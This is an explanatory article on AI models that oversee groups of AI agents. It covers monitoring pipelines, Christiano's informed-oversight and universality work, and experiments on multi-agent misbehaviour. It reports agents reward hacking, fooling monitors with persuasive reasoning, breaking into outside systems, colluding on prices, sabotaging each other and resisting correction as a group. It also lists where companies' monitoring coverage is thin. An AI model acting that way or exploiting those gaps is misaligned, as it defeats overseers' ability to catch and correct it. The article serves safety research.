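# AI models that supervise other AI agents, and whether they can understand what many agents do together

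## What is a supervising model, and why is one placed over other agents?

A supervising model, also called an overseer, is an AI model that watches, grades or directs other AI agents. Companies increasingly place one over a group of agents because the agents produce more than the companies' staff can read. But a group of agents may do harm or reach a wrong result because of how their work combines, even when each agent's part looks sound. People who rely on a supervising model therefore depend on it to notice problems that don't show in any one agent's work.

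### Agents and their records

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Reid and colleagues use "plans" to mean only that the model produces output that would count as planning if a person produced it. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it. A coding agent fixing a bug, for example, opens a file, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error and tries something else, perhaps for hours.

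*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Programmers can inspect a program before it runs, but an agent works out its course of action only as it runs, so anyone checking that course of action must do so during the run or afterwards.

Supervising models check the record, or transcript, of an agent's run, which logs its actions, their results and any written reasoning. That reasoning, called visible reasoning or chain of thought, is the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Models read and write in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and every model has a context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. An agent on a long task can fill its window and must then summarise its earlier work to make room.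 A supervising model with a window of the same size cannot hold the full records of a hundred such agents at once.

### Orchestrator, monitor and judge

An orchestrator is a supervising model that assigns subtasks to agents and combines their results. It need not be the strongest model in the group. NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems* describes a small model, Orchestrator-8B, that decides which larger models and tools to use for each problem. It outscored GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, on three benchmarks and cost less to run. NVIDIA trained it with rewards for accurate answers, low cost and short waits, which doesn't establish how well it understands the work it gets back.

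A monitor reviews what agents do and flags problems, but does not assign them work. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how this usually works inside AI companies. The monitor reads transcripts and flags suspicious activity, then human reviewers judge whether the flagged cases are concerning and decide how to respond.

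A judge scores agents' work during training. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. When no automatic test can tell whether the work is good, developers may have a model assign the score. The judge has to account for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the reward by cheating instead of doing the task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, likens agents to amoral students with a mostly absent teacher.

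A judge's verdict changes the agent, but a monitor's flag doesn't have to, and OpenAI deliberately keeps the two separate. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that when a monitor flags a training sample for misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intend), the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training. A model that loses reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it, which would leave less evidence for the monitor to detect.

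### What reaches the supervising model

In its simplest form, supervision is arranged as a small tree. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents handle the intake of new clients. A compliance officer oversees one supervising model, which oversees three agents: one verifies identities, another pulls credit histories, and a third looks for compliance risks. Instructions travel down the tree and reports travel up, and the officer may never see an agent's record.

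What the supervising model can know depends on what it receives. It may receive only the final outputs, here a client file with a recommendation to accept. It may also receive a record of each agent's actions, such as which databases it searched and which forms it sent. If the agents' reasoning is visible, the supervising model can also read their stated grounds for each step. Messages between agents show what the identity agent passed on to the credit agent, and they may be the only written record of one agent relying on another. If the supervising model receives only summaries, it knows only what those summaries include.

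A supervising model can do worse when it has more text to read. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined an incident with Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and found that the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the chain of thought and around 50% when it could not. A persuasive justification in the agent's reasoning had probably misled the monitor. The figures come from Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a Spanish-language comparison of how three AI companies monitor their own agents.

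### Why people delegate the watching

The plainest reason to place a model over other agents is that they produce more activity than people can review. Apollo Research wrote in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), which announced a monitoring product, that human attention becomes the bottleneck once an organisation moves from one experimental agent to a fleet of hundreds. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI began a review to find out which outside systems its agents had entered without permission. The Indian Express reported that the review covers 50 petabytes of data, uses AI to sift it, and costs more than $500,000 a day. For Foster, attention is the central issue, because overseeing agents means deciding where to look, whereas overseeing ordinary software means giving commands.

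Speed is another reason to use a supervising model. Srikumar and Nguyen note that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. If an agent overstates a research result, a reviewer can correct it the next day, but nobody can call back private data that an agent has put on the public internet. Stopping that kind of action requires judging it before it happens, as fast as the agent works.

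Cost is a reason both for and against using a supervising model. Human review is expensive and wears people out. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres, who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. AI review takes computing power. Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations in model outputs at first added 23% to the computing bill, and the company cut that to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and saving the expensive analysis for the small share that looked risky.

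The person stays in the tree but now reads the supervising model's flags instead of the records. If the model raises no flag, the person reads nothing.

### Practice in 2026

Apollo Research, which studies AI safety and sells monitoring software, applies the same cost-saving approach to agents. *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a monitor that checks each action of a coding agent before it takes effect. Of every thousand actions, fixed rules decide about 550 immediately, for instance by allowing most file reads. A cheap, fast model checks the other 450. Apollo chose this model to err on the side of caution, so it sends about 60 actions to a stronger, more expensive model for a final decision. On average, the stronger model blocks fewer than one of the original thousand.

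Both models score severity from 1 (entirely benign) to 10 (catastrophic for the organisation). Apollo defines severity as the loss of control that an action causes or reveals. The word "reveals" matters for long tasks. If an agent takes major shortcuts in the first ten minutes of a multi-hour experiment, that work may be easy to redo, but the shortcuts are evidence about how the agent will behave for the rest of the run.

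To test Watcher Live, Apollo planted failures of known severity in real records, producing a test set of 1,965 tool calls (single uses of a tool) from 900 sessions. The monitor caught 92.9% of the high-severity failures, including every one in the top two grades. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that a monitor wrongly flags, was zero. It added 3–5% to the cost of running the agents and 6–8% to the time they took. These results are good for the added cost, but Apollo chose its models and thresholds to do well on these same evaluations, and the monitor may miss unfamiliar kinds of failure more often.

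*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's plan to treat its internal agents as possible "insider threats", much as a security team would treat an employee who might turn against the company. Other AI systems that the company trusts supervise each working agent by reviewing its reasoning, actions and plans. When an action is low-risk and reversible, a supervisor can read the transcript later and staff can repair any damage, but it has to block the most dangerous actions in real time. The company plans to judge the whole system by the fraction of traffic it monitors, the fraction of misaligned behaviour it catches and how quickly it responds.

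DeepMind has tested a prototype of the delayed kind of monitor on a million coding tasks. In most of the events it flagged, the agent had no hostile intent but had misread its instructions or been overeager to reach the user's goal. A monitor's everyday work therefore requires a good understanding of what the user wanted.

OpenAI expanded its own monitoring system after hundreds of its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system's four layers, and NDTV Profit explains what each one examines. Lightweight classifiers first scan the model's internal activity, and a random 5% of what they clear still goes on for review in case they missed something. Next, a model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the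 case from the available transcripts. For sensitive work, a last layer compares the agent's record with outside evidence, such as network logs, before deciding whether to alert a person. A monitor can also have a job stopped. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of the order.

Human oversight of these systems is limited. Diario TI reports that at OpenAI, only alerts from the most advanced training runs can reach a responder at any hour. Alerts from other work go out during office hours, and alerts are switched off for the internal traffic of Codex, the company's coding agent. Anthropic reviews its internal transcripts after the fact, and METR found that human review there was running days behind. For part of the traffic, Anthropic checks only a 0.2% sample. Its monitors are also weaker than the models they watch,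 an arrangement that researchers in scalable oversight are trying to make reliable.

Most of this checking covers one agent or one action at a time, with some exceptions. Apollo sells a companion product that gives security teams a view across all agent sessions, and OpenAI's misalignment reviewers compare reports from different cases to find recurring patterns. Comparing reports this way can reveal what many agents did separately, but it can miss work that several agents divided among themselves, because the parts may look different from one report to the next.

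### What official rules ask

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that humans be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act does not define "agent", although an agent meets every element of its definition of an AI system. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The bank's supervising model could help the compliance officer oversee the agents. But if the officer sees only what the model reports, the oversight is limited by how well the model understood what was happening.

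In the United States the task falls largely to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Its guidance so far is voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA, recommends that developers monitor agents for unexpected activity and validate the monitors. (The document uses "super intelligence" where others write "AI" because a September 2026 executive order required federal agencies to use the term.) Its definition of an agent includes systems with several sub-agents and software that orchestrates them. But it recommends that operators set boundaries agent by agent, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. NIST's separate tenets for agent identity would make every agent traceable to whoever launched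 it and keep its actions in a log that it cannot alter, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). A supervisor needs this information to know which agent did what, but it does not show the combined effect of those actions.

Tested measures for overseeing a group of agents are missing. Reid and colleagues recommend controls that depend on evaluating multi-agent systems, which they list as a gap. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (June 2026) announced up to $10 million, with several other funders, for researchers to work on such problems. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitors are particularly likely to miss coordination visible only at the group level. Arora added that when the agents belong to two companies, neither company can see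 the whole exchange.

Suppose the bank's identity agent accepts a doubtful document because the credit history matches it, but the credit agent found that history by searching for the details on the same document. A monitor that judges each agent's record separately (per-agent reading) would find two sensible decisions. Reading the records together as one body of evidence (joint reading) could reveal that each check relies on the other and that nobody has verified the client. The question is whether a supervising model can understand what the records show together, or only what each shows separately.

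## What would it mean for a supervisor to understand a group of agents?

A supervising model may know what each agent in a group did without knowing what the group achieved, why it acted as it did, or what it will do next. People use "understand" for all four kinds of knowledge. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano attempted a more exact definition by asking what it would take for a supervisor to know everything relevant that the supervised system knows.

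### Four kinds of knowledge

Suppose a company has 20 agents rewrite the software that takes its customers' payments, and the orchestrator tells them to reduce failed payments. One agent writes code that sends each payment request and resends it if no answer arrives within five seconds. Another agent writes code that gives each request it receives a new reference number. Both choices look sensible, and both agents' tests pass. But when the network is slow, the original request and its repeat can both get through. They have different reference numbers, so the software treats them as two purchases and charges the customer twice.

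A supervising model that has read all 20 records can list every change and say which agent made it. But it knows what the group achieved only if it has also connected the rule about resending with the rule about numbering, because neither record mentions double charges. The same problem can arise when agents do research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about using agents for safety research, warns that even correct results could be combined wrongly and lead to an overconfident judgement that a system is safe.

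Knowing why the fault happened is a further step. In this example, the group was trying to lower the number of failed payments, and a double charge doesn't count as a failed payment. A supervisor that misses this may treat the fault as a simple mistake, have the numbering fixed and investigate no further.

Understanding a group can also mean predicting what happens next. If traffic grows before a holiday, more requests will go unanswered, and agents that are still trying to lower the count may shorten the wait to three seconds, which produces more repeats. A supervisor might predict this because it has seen other groups do it, without knowing why they do. Or it might know the reason and still predict wrongly because nobody told it about the holiday. The four kinds of knowledge don't come in a fixed order. An accountant with the bank statements, for example, could discover the double charges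 without opening a single record.

### The informed oversight problem

Christiano described the informed oversight problem in 2016 for the simpler case of one supervisor and one agent. The supervisor judges the agent during training, but the agent may come across something relevant that the supervisor doesn't know.

His example is an agent that must write an original story but copies from an obscure book instead. The story looks new to the judge, who would have to search an enormous number of books to find the source, while the agent needed only one. If the judge gives copied and original stories the same score, training does nothing to discourage copying.

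A more capable judge can fail in the same way, because general ability doesn't reveal which book the agent used. *Informed oversight*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, collects tasks in which good work is easy to produce and hard to check. In the clearest example, the agent must choose an input that begins with 111 and submit only its hash, a scrambled form that nobody can feasibly reverse. The agent knows whether it has done the task because it chose the input. The supervisor sees only the hash, so it can't tell, no matter how much more capable it is than the agent.

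In that case the agent can settle the matter by handing over the input. Other faults are harder to rule out. Another Arbital example is an agent that must produce pictures of cats with no secret message inside. Whoever hid a message could prove it is there by showing how to read it, but an honest agent has no short proof that there is none. A commenter on the entry asks how, in general, to get an agent to supply the arguments against its own work.

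One proposed remedy is to let the supervisor see the agent's thinking as well as its output. The supervisor would then have all the agent's information, but it would also have to understand how the agent thinks. Reading the visible reasoning of today's agents provides part of that understanding. It helps less with the payment system, where neither agent's reasoning mentions double charges because neither agent knew about both rules.

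A supervisor could also refuse to reward anything whose benefits it can't foresee. Christiano objects that the agent would then have no incentive to use knowledge the supervisor lacks, so developers who supervised this way would get worse results than those who didn't. If the supervisor instead rewards whatever seems to have turned out well, the agent may learn to make results look good. For example, an agent rewarded whenever its owner sees no sign of an attack could disable the alarms. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts a related effect in research, where training pressure would leave mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

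Christiano concluded that the supervisor has to know every relevant thing the agent knows. In 2019 he tried to define that condition precisely.

### Ascription universality

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) says, roughly, that a supervisor has "ascription universality" if it is better informed than any computation up to a certain size. A computation here can be any process that turns inputs into outputs, including an agent, a training run or a large group of agents working together.

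The definition begins by ascribing beliefs to a computation, which means working out from the outside what it could be said to believe. The computation doesn't need to have a mind. An observer can ask the supervisor questions and take its answers as its beliefs. The supervised computation may not answer honestly, or at all, so Christiano allows several other methods. An observer can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves which positions it treats as strong. An observer can also ask which facts the computation's behaviour depends on. If a program outputs 1 for a number but would have output 0 had the number not been prime, then in this sense the program "knows" that the number is prime. Beliefs can also be ascribed to just one part of a computation.

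Only "reasonable" methods count, and by Christiano's informal test, a method is not reasonable if it does the hard work itself. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question will say that a famous theorem is true, but anyone who concludes that the program knows the theorem has supplied that knowledge themselves.

Next comes the comparison of two sets of beliefs. It would be natural to call the supervisor better informed if its estimate of every quantity were more accurate, but no supervisor could meet that standard. Even learning a true fact makes some estimates worse. Someone who learns that a program passed all its tests will reasonably think a fault less likely, and will be further from the truth if there is one. Christiano therefore brings in an observer and asks whose estimates the observer would trust. The supervisor's beliefs "dominate" the computation's beliefs if the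 following holds for every X and every Φ of the permitted kinds:

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

- E is the observer's expectation: the average of the values a quantity might take, each weighted by how likely the observer thinks it is.
- E₁ is the supervisor's expectation, and E₂ is the expectation ascribed to the computation.
- X is any quantity that can't grow without limit, such as the share of customers whom the new software charges twice.
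- Φ(E₁, E₂) (Φ is the Greek letter phi) is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs. It must be simple to define, and in essence it may concern only a limited number of estimates, each given approximately.
- The upright bar means "given that".

The left side is the observer's best estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is the observer's best estimate, after learning Φ, of the supervisor's estimate of X. Under the equation, the two are always equal. Suppose the observer learns that the supervisor puts the share of double-charged customers at about 1%, while the group's work implies 30%. If the supervisor dominates the group, the observer also settles on about 1%. An observer who moves towards 30% must think that the group has information the supervisor lacks.

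For any fixed supervisor, some computation is too sophisticated, so Christiano's last step is to define a family of supervisors, written A[C], whose resources grow with the computation C that they oversee. The family is ascription universal if, for every C, A[C] dominates every reasonable ascription of beliefs to C. In a practical version, the supervisor may also study C itself, for instance by reading a transcript of C's work.

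Such a supervisor would solve the informed oversight problem, at least during training. If the reward for each action is the supervisor's estimate of how good the action is, and the agent always picks the action with the highest reward, then the supervisor must expect the chosen action to be better than the alternatives. The observer trusts the supervisor's estimates over both the agent's and the observer's own, so the observer must expect the same. The copied story would get a low score, because a supervisor that knew what the agent knew would know about the book.

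### The group as one computation

Under the definition, C can be one agent or all 20, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose the company has a separate copy of a monitor read each agent's record. The copy that reads about resending may know everything its agent knew, and so may the copy that reads about numbering. Each copy can then dominate its own agent.

When C is the whole group, E₂ contains both rules. An observer who knows something about payment software and learns of both rules will expect double charges, and the equation requires the supervisor's estimate to be equally high. Neither copy's estimate is that high, because neither has seen both rules. None of the company's 20 monitors would therefore dominate the group, even though each is well informed.

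A group can also be said to hold beliefs that no member worked out. Christiano gave this as a reason for making the definition so general. He expected that in a large enough group of people, some ideas would spread and others would die out, and that this selection might produce systems with "beliefs" of their own, which a universal supervisor should match as well. The same could happen among agents that share notes. Suppose hundreds of them copy whichever coding habits got earlier work through review. After a month, the surviving habits reflect what the reviewers fail to check, though no agent investigated the reviewers. A supervisor that matched the group's beliefs would know what the reviewers miss.

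Such a supervisor would be expensive to run. Christiano wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, and in one version he hoped that a supervisor with k times C's computing budget would be enough, for some fixed k greater than 1. If C is the whole group, the supervisor would need more computing power than all 20 agents combined. By comparison, Apollo Research's monitor added only a few per cent to the cost of running its agents.

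Christiano said that a supervisor needing ten times as much computation as the agent is practical if it scores fewer than a tenth of the agent's actions. That can work in training, where the agent learns from the actions that are scored, but it works less well for monitoring a live group. A monitor that reads a random tenth of all actions has about a one in a hundred chance of reading both of the actions that together cause the double charges.

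### Objections and replies

The definition depends on the observer's viewpoint. To satisfy the equation, the supervisor must draw every conclusion that the observer would draw from the same information, but it can miss anything the observer would miss. If the company's manager knows nothing about payment software, a supervisor could satisfy the equation from the manager's viewpoint and still overlook the double charges.

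Christiano accepted this dependence. In the comments on *Towards formalizing universality*, one reader objected that the sensible default is to distrust a viewpoint that knows less than one's own. Christiano replied that if an observer who knows little chemistry expects an AI system to do well, people should be fairly reassured, even though the system might cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have foreseen. He also blamed the difficulty on a deficient definition, which he expected to replace before anyone relied on it. The current definition still has some merit, because it requires the observer to go on trusting the supervisor after learning any permitted fact about either set of beliefs, so ignorance of what the group believes isn't enough to satisfy it.

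The same dependence makes the equation too demanding in another way. If the observer has just thought of a random number, the supervisor must know the number too, or the observer won't defer to it on that question. A reader proposed a looser equation, under which the observer starts from the supervisor's estimate and learns nothing more about X from Φ. Christiano gave a counterexample in which the supervisor and the group both know the sales of two shops, but only the observer knows which shop matters. The supervisor's best estimate is the average of the two. The observer would still learn something from the group's figure for the right shop, so the looser equation also fails, even though the group knows nothing that the supervisor doesn't.

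Christiano left "reasonable" ascription undefined and called it the biggest source of informality in the definition. One critic argued that nobody can deduce a system's beliefs from its behaviour alone without first assuming how rational it is, so an observer who claims to ascribe beliefs is really prescribing them. Christiano answered a similar worry, about whether a program that converts image files believes one format is better, by saying that he doesn't assume there is a fact of the matter. In his view, the supervisor has to match every reasonable ascription, and arbitrary ones are easy to match because an observer has no reason to trust a belief if the computation did nothing to make it accurate. This reply deals with arbitrary ascriptions, but it leaves open how much of a belief comes from the computation and how much from the interpreter. That question matters for the payment system,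 where the group produced both rules and someone else has to connect them.

Another dispute concerns reasoning that works even though no one can explain why. Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) discusses Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician whose results often came to him in unexplained flashes. HCH is Christiano's idealised supervisor, a person who can consult copies of the same person, who can consult further copies. Zhu accepted that step-by-step reasoning can check Ramanujan's results but doubted that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. Wei Dai, another critic, added that working out how an opaque computation functions might take far more computing power than running it, in which case a supervisor limited to a fixed multiple of the power needed to run it would not have enough.

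Christiano replied that a supervisor may rely on an intuition just because it has worked before. It needs to examine the process behind the intuition only when that process holds further facts that past results can't confirm. The worry is that a process could give true answers to earn trust and exploit that trust later. By this account, the supervisor must find out what information the process holds, but doesn't have to understand everything it does. I think this reply narrows Dai's objection but doesn't remove it, because finding that information may require analyzing the process piece by piece.

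Readers have also had trouble connecting two formulations of the idea. Evan Hubinger's *nuances with ascription universality* (2019) describes a single system whose open statements contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. This property is closer to honesty than to superior knowledge. A reader pointed out that a light-sensitive street lamp seems to have it, since the lamp "states" that it is dark by switching on and has no other information to reveal, yet it would be useless as a supervisor. The reader's best guess was that Hubinger's version describes the system under supervision. If so, the two formulations fit together, because a supervisor can know as much as an honest group by understanding what the group says. Christiano commented that Hubinger's version differs from his own and is "probably a better approach in the long run", though harder to use in his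 arguments.

Hubinger found a gap in both versions. If someone replaced a deceptive system with a table listing the answer it would give to every question, an inspector looking only for hidden thoughts would find none, because the table does no thinking, but its answers would be just as deceptive. He proposes also ascribing beliefs to whatever produced the system, including its training. Complete records of a group's work may therefore not be enough for a supervisor to understand the group if the agents' habits came from training that the supervisor never saw.

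A supervisor that knows everything the group knows may still be unable to predict what the group will do. Christiano separated the problem of knowing what an agent knows from the problem of predicting its behavior. An agent might behave well until someone factors a particular enormous number, and then behave badly. Before then, the agent can't really be said to know that it will change, so it may have no knowledge of the change for the supervisor to share.

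### Understanding enough to stop or correct the group

A company might settle for a supervisor that understands just enough to know when to intervene. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore such a standard in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans would involve tampering with the cameras while a thief takes the diamond. To predict the footage correctly, the system must have worked out in some form that the tampering would happen. If the system truthfully told people that the diamond would be gone, they could reject the plan without learning how the theft would work.

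The hard part is training a system to give that answer. People can supply correct answers only for cases they can check. On those cases, a system that reports what it has worked out gives the same answers as a system that predicts what a person would say after watching the footage. The two differ only when the footage would fool people, and Christiano and colleagues found no simple training method that reliably produces the first kind. A group is harder still, because the crucial fact may not be inside any one agent. The diamond's guard contains that fact, but it is possible that none of the 20 payment agents has worked out that customers will pay twice. Each could then truthfully answer that it knows of no such fault.

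Another weaker rule came up in the discussion of *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*. The supervisor could treat as problematic any computation that it can't understand within a set number of steps. It would then need to recognise the limits of its understanding, which is easier than understanding everything. But it would block good work whenever the reasons for it are obscure, and would have blocked much of Ramanujan's. The rule also offers little protection when the supervisor wrongly believes that it has understood, as it might with the two payment rules, since each is clear when read alone.

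Christiano is still working on the harder goal. In *returning to arc*, he announced his return, as executive director, to the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the diamond example. The centre is trying to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks' behaviour and use those explanations to detect misalignment. He calls this an ambitious bet.

For the payment company, stopping the group takes less understanding than correcting it. A test that sends one purchase through a slow network and produces more than one charge would justify halting the launch, even if nobody knew which rules were to blame. To repair the software, the supervisor has to find the two rules. A lasting correction also depends on knowing why the group chose them, because the agents may bring the fault back in another form if the orchestrator keeps asking only for fewer failed payments.

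## Can agents that are each well behaved do harm together?

In the payment example, the agents whose software charged customers twice had each done sensible work. In experiments with real agents, teams have recommended predatory loans that a single copy of the same model refused to recommend, and agents acting as competing sellers have settled on a common price without exchanging messages. Other groups have done as well as a single agent or better, so a supervisor can't infer from the members' behaviour whether the group will behave better or worse than they do.

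### Why a group can differ from its members

A property "composes" if a group has it whenever all its members do. Some safety properties compose. For example, if no agent in a group has any route to the internet, the group has none either. Other safety properties don't compose, because they depend on what the members can do together. Suppose one agent can read customers' files but can't send anything outside the company, and another can send outside email but can't open the files. Neither can leak a file alone, but they can do it together if they can pass each other messages. A supervisor that checks each agent's permissions separately would approve both.

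*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this is the smallest possible case. The case involves three capabilities (reading, sending and leaking) and one rule, that leaking requires both reading and sending. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that agents with proofs of safety can be unsafe as a group. Both papers prove that such combinations exist, but experiments are needed to find out how often ordinary agents form them.

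### A consultancy and a software team made of agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with a single agent running on the same model. They gave both the same 12 tasks, each with a business goal that conflicted with an ethical one.

An AI consultancy received ten tasks, each resembling conduct that a US federal agency had acted against, such as the discriminatory lending for which Countrywide Financial paid $335 million. Its agents worked as managers, specialists and interns and emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. For comparison, a single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine the colleagues' discussion before writing its own proposal. Seven models from different developers then graded every proposal from 1 to 7 on two scales.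 The business scale came from consulting competitions and measured qualities such as innovation, cost savings and speed. The ethics scale came from Anthropic's constitution, the published principles it uses to train its Claude models, and covered matters such as discrimination and privacy.

The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coding agents that approved one another's code. One task was to build a news recommender, which was scored on how many views its 50 chosen articles received and how many of those articles were misinformation. The other was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was scored on the average cost per patient and the share of sepsis cases it missed. These tasks needed no graders, because the researchers could run the finished programs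 on new data. They converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 1.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. One of the widest gaps was on a loan task, in which a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%. The bank mentions that its most profitable customers are often low-income households and people in certain minority communities, who refinance frequently and pay late fees. The single agent refused to target them and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers through low-income zip codes, offering them automatic refinancing after 18 months and preparing paperwork to limit regulators' scrutiny. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

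Refusals explain only part of the difference between teams and single agents. Single agents refused more tasks, and a refusal gets the top ethics score, but excluding refusals only narrows the consultancy's ethics gap from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the seven-point scale. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also scored the teams lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

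The transcripts suggest why. When a manager divided a task, the instructions tended to omit the ethical concern, so no agent kept track of the group's ethical goal. Agents with broad roles raised objections, while agents assigned web searches or financial projections did the work without objecting. The objections had little effect. Agents busy with their own subtasks ignored emails about ethics and later stopped writing to the colleagues who had sent them.

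In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation that listed minimising misinformation as a goal. Another agent wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be misinformation at the top. Neither saw the other's work. Misinformation made up 88% of the finished system's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent's system.

A monitor reading the first agent's record would find nothing wrong. A monitor reading the second agent's record could catch the fault, but only if it knew the goal of the whole project, because code that ranks articles by a score may be what the agent was asked to write for its subtask. Ignored objections are harder to catch this way. The objector's record shows an agent behaving well, and the only sign of trouble in its colleagues' later records is that nobody sent a needed email.

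The gap depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The ethics gap fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the sepsis task. On the news task it stayed at 0.142, because single agents and teams improved by the same amount. Sonnet 4's gaps were about as large as Opus 4.1's. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap, but its single agents also scored low on ethics. The researchers chose tasks in which the two goals conflict, so their results don't measure how often teams go wrong in ordinary work.

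### When nobody tests the whole product

Despite the improvement in Opus 4.5, a more capable model does not always have a smaller gap between teams and single agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared the two for five Claude models, using teams of one project manager and eight coding agents. The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on the sepsis task. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for its teams' programs than for its single agents' programs. The same model had the smallest gap on the news recommender task, at 3 points, so a company that tested only that task would not have found the sepsis problem.

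Averaged over the five models, single agents beat teams by 24 percentage points on the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and note whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, or tried to fix it. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. The researchers observed the behaviours but did not control them, so the adjustment can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. On the news task, the behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap.

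A coding agent in such a team can finish its assigned part and do nothing wrong, while the team fails because nobody ran a test. Sonnet 4.6 judged the agents individually and still found this pattern, but the researchers had told it what to look for and how well the finished program had performed. A monitor of a live team wouldn't know how well the program performed unless somebody had tested the whole program.

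### Agents that compete

The agents in these teams shared a goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents with separate goals. One of its examples is a Bertrand pricing game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Three to eight agents acted as sellers, each paying the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

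When sellers explicitly agree on prices through a messaging channel, a monitor could find the agreement in any one seller's messages. Without the channel, each seller's record shows it looking at public prices and choosing its own, as an honest seller might. The monitor would have to compare the sellers to see that they had stopped competing.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model the job of rewriting the same software in three different languages. At first, none knew that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to disable one another's accounts and shut down one another's programs.

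Anthropic ran this conflict 120 times for each model, for up to four hours a run. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or didn't end at all. Mythos agents often locked out their rivals before making peace, so more capable models weren't simply more peaceable. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see whose version ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their user had set.

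Checking agents one at a time would work fairly well for catching the sabotage, because disabling a colleague's account looks bad in any record. It would work less well for finding the cause, because each agent's instruction was reasonable and the conflict is visible only when the instructions are compared. A supervisor that blamed the most aggressive agent and restarted it with the same instruction would probably cause the same fight again. It might also mark the truce as a failure, since two of the three records end with an agent abandoning its assignment.

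### Agents that accept correction only when alone

A person could end a fight like this by stopping the agents, if the agents allow it. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts that kind of correction. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group.

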